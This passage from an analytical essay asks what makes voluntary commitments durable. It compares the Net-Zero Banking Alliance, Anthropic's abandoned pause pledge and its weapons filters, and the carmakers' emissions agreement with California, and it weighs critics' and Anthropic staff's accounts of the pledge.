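There is little reason for confidence in the size of that difference. The researchers estimated eight unknown quantities from only eight years of observations, and four of the estimates ended up at limits the researchers had set in advance. They also measured compliance after 150 model years, when a full cycle takes 80 to 160, so part of the difference could reflect where each industry was in its cycle.

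A second model, in *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (2026), produces a larger gap through a different mechanism. Cheating spreads by imitation, and the enforcement budget is a share of what honest taxpayers contribute. When more people cheat, revenue falls, enforcement weakens and cheating spreads further. Keeping a society compliant then costs a fraction of what it would cost to restore compliance after a collapse. This trap disappears if the enforcement budget is a fixed sum. The model's numbers don't come from real tax data, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure it.

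That mechanism could matter for AI if developers pay for their own oversight. An evaluation body funded by voluntary members would lose money each time a company left, just as the need for checks was growing. A fixed public budget would avoid this unless legislators cut it for other reasons.

### Terms that depend on rivals

A company can afford a costly safeguard more easily if its competitors adopt it too. But each company loses its reason to keep the safeguard when others drop it.

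The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which started in 2021 with United Nations backing, followed this pattern. Its members pledged to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. Goldman Sachs left on December 6, 2024, a month after Trump won the election. By January 7, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had also left.

The six largest US banks had therefore left their climate alliance before Trump took office. This looks like an early response to his election, though the banks were under other pressure too. Republican state officials had long accused climate alliances of breaking antitrust law, and the banks had reason to expect more support for that view in Washington. Each departure also made the next one easier, because later departures attract less criticism and the last bank to stay becomes the obvious target for opponents.

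The remaining members loosened the alliance's requirements in April 2025. More large banks left that summer, this time from outside the United States, and in October the members voted to shut the alliance down. Banks that left could keep their own climate targets, and several said they would. Within about two months of leaving, Wells Fargo dropped its net-zero goal for the emissions it finances.

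AI developers' safety standards could sink if each developer reserves the right to match its least careful rival. Suppose three developers with this policy test each new model for six, five and four weeks. The first two can cut their tests to four weeks. If the third then cuts its test to two weeks, the others can follow, and nobody has broken a promise. A four-week minimum that applies whatever rivals do would prevent the cuts to two weeks.

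Anthropic's rewritten policy has such a minimum, its existing weapons safeguards, and adds terms that depend on competitors in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a model that could greatly speed up research, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
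| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The two promises to delay don't cover the situation that Anthropic says it fears most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The first promise requires a clear lead, which Anthropic wouldn't have, and the second requires every close competitor to be careful enough. If Anthropic had four close competitors and each had an independent 80 percent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four were would be only 41 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they were, which it may not be able to get.

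The third promise can only raise standards. It resembles what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a good practice and competitors copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have told them.

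This is one executive's account of his own strategy, but safety frameworks did spread. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then drew on them. They also worry that the same companies will now copy Anthropic's weaker promises without copying its new public reports. Imitation can lower standards in this way, and the weaker promises are easier to copy.

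### Contracts, products and corporate structure

The five carmakers' agreement with California is the best argument for putting a commitment in a contract, because the companies couldn't rewrite it alone after an election. But a contract helps only if the other party wants the commitment to last, and the Pentagon wanted to remove Anthropic's two limits on military use.

A commitment can also become part of a product. Anthropic's weapons filters are built into the systems that serve its customers, and Williams and Freund note how much effort the company put into the filters. Removing them would take work, and someone would have to decide it was worth doing. A promise about future security exists only as text, so a company can delete it without changing how anything works.

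Corporate structure has a weaker record of making safety commitments last. DeepMind's founders agreed to sell the AI company to Google in 2014 partly because Google agreed to an ethics board. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), says Google then did not keep its promises about the board. OpenAI's nonprofit parent shares nearly all its directors with the company it oversees.

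Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, the board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, but does not need its approval. A separate body restrains a company much more if it can block changes.

### A costly procedure for amendment

President Trump was able to end Biden's 2023 order on AI testing by himself, but California's AI statute survived a year of federal attempts to override it, because changing a state law requires a legislature, Congress or a court. The two measures also differed in political support, but the number of people who had to agree to the change surely mattered.

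Few people have to agree to a change in a company's safety framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to warn outsiders beforehand. Anthropic issued four more versions in the five months after the February rewrite.

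A notice period would be an easy improvement. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that staff could follow early discussion of a new approach from January 2025 and had wide access to drafts for at least three months before its release. Outsiders still relied on the old text during that time. If Anthropic had published a draft three months ahead, critics could have objected before the board voted, and competitors could have said whether they would accept the old rules if Anthropic kept them.

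But a rule that is hard to change can lock in a mistake, and people still disagree about whether the pause pledge was one.

### Was the pause pledge meant to bind?

Anthropic had always been free to revise its scaling policy or use the policy's escape clause, though the text sounded binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

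Critics say that Anthropic's staff made the policy sound even stronger. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to abandon them. According to Habryka, some also said the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

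Mowshowitz also reproduces an older exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger now says he was explaining what the policy's conditions were, not promising that Anthropic would never change them. That is a fair reading of the exchange by itself, but someone told that the conditions for a pause are very clear will naturally assume the company intends to pause when it meets them.

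Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that a voluntary pause without regulation was never a core goal. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and says they were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test practices that could later become law, and build agreement about the risks. He and his collaborators suggested from the start that companies include an escape clause in case reckless competitors kept going. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

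Karnofsky's account of his own aims is believable, and even Habryka agrees that Karnofsky described the pledge as weaker than other staff did. But Karnofsky wasn't working at Anthropic when it made the commitment, so his aims don't settle what the company led people to expect. Habryka's account relies on his memory of private conversations. Thomas partly supports it. He says the original text and many employees' statements presented a "much more ironclad view" than the new policy does. He calls this poor judgment and includes himself among those who acted badly. He also says the early versions never made clear what a "commitment" was.

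The evidence therefore supports the critics' account of the impression Anthropic created, which mattered because people relied on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, says the company and its staff used the pledge to dismiss objections, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Thomas agrees that the pledge played some role in recruitment but doubts that it made regulation less likely.

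Several critics think Anthropic should not have kept the pledge. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says abandoning it was right, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz thinks breaking the commitments officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later would have. Williams and Freund compare three options: pausing and falling behind, keeping the pledge and using the escape clause when the time came, or dropping the pledge and explaining why. They prefer the last, partly because the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added.

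Karnofsky says that harsh reactions to revisions of safety commitments are harmful because they make companies afraid to admit mistakes or try ambitious policies. Mowshowitz answers that public anger was the only way to enforce the pledge. If a company can announce a promise, benefit from it for two years and then withdraw it without criticism, nobody has reason to value its next promise.

Both arguments have some merit, and a company can address both by stating in advance how it may change a commitment. For example, it could pledge to pause in a given situation unless its board publishes its reasons for not pausing 90 days earlier. This pledge is weaker than an unconditional one, but it is more honest, and outsiders can check whether the company followed it.

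Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 complicates the dispute because it came nine months after the company gave up its promise to slow down. According to Nolan, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without binding itself. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide in January whether to extend it, so nobody else could have relied on it beforehand. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so, but it is unclear whether six weeks is long enough.

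### Four commitments compared

The table rates two commitments that collapsed and two that outlasted political change. The ratings are judgments, and four cases with known outcomes can't show which feature matters most. Anthropic's two commitments are the most informative pair because the company and amendment procedure were the same. They differ mainly in whether they depended on rivals and whether the company had already built them into its products.

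| Feature | Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Anthropic's pause pledge | Anthropic's weapons filters | Carmakers' agreement with California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording outsiders can check | Partial: common goal for 2050, but banks set their own interim targets | Partial: clear trigger, but vague requirements for later safety levels | Partial: at least as robust as the first version | Strong: emission limits through the 2026 model year |
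| Outside enforcer | Weak | Weak until California's law took effect in 2026, then partial | Partial: California's law, and outsiders can test the filters | Strong: California can enforce the contract |
| Cost of reversal | Weak: staying had become politically risky | Partial: lost trust, but little sign of lost business | Partial: outsiders would probably notice weaker filters | Strong: breach of contract |
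| Rivals | Strong at first, then a reason to leave | Weak: escape clause if rivals were less careful | Strong: applies whatever rivals do | Partial: five companies joined, but General Motors did not |
| Place in contracts, products or structure | Weak | Weak: existed mainly as policy text | Strong: part of the product | Strong: signed contracts and vehicle designs |
| Costly amendment | Weak: a bank could simply leave | Weak: board approval | Weak: board approval | Strong: needs California's consent |
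| **What happened** | Six largest US banks left by January 2025; closed that October | Dropped in February 2026 | Still in place in December 2026 | Outlasted the 2020 election; companies defended California's powers in 2022 |
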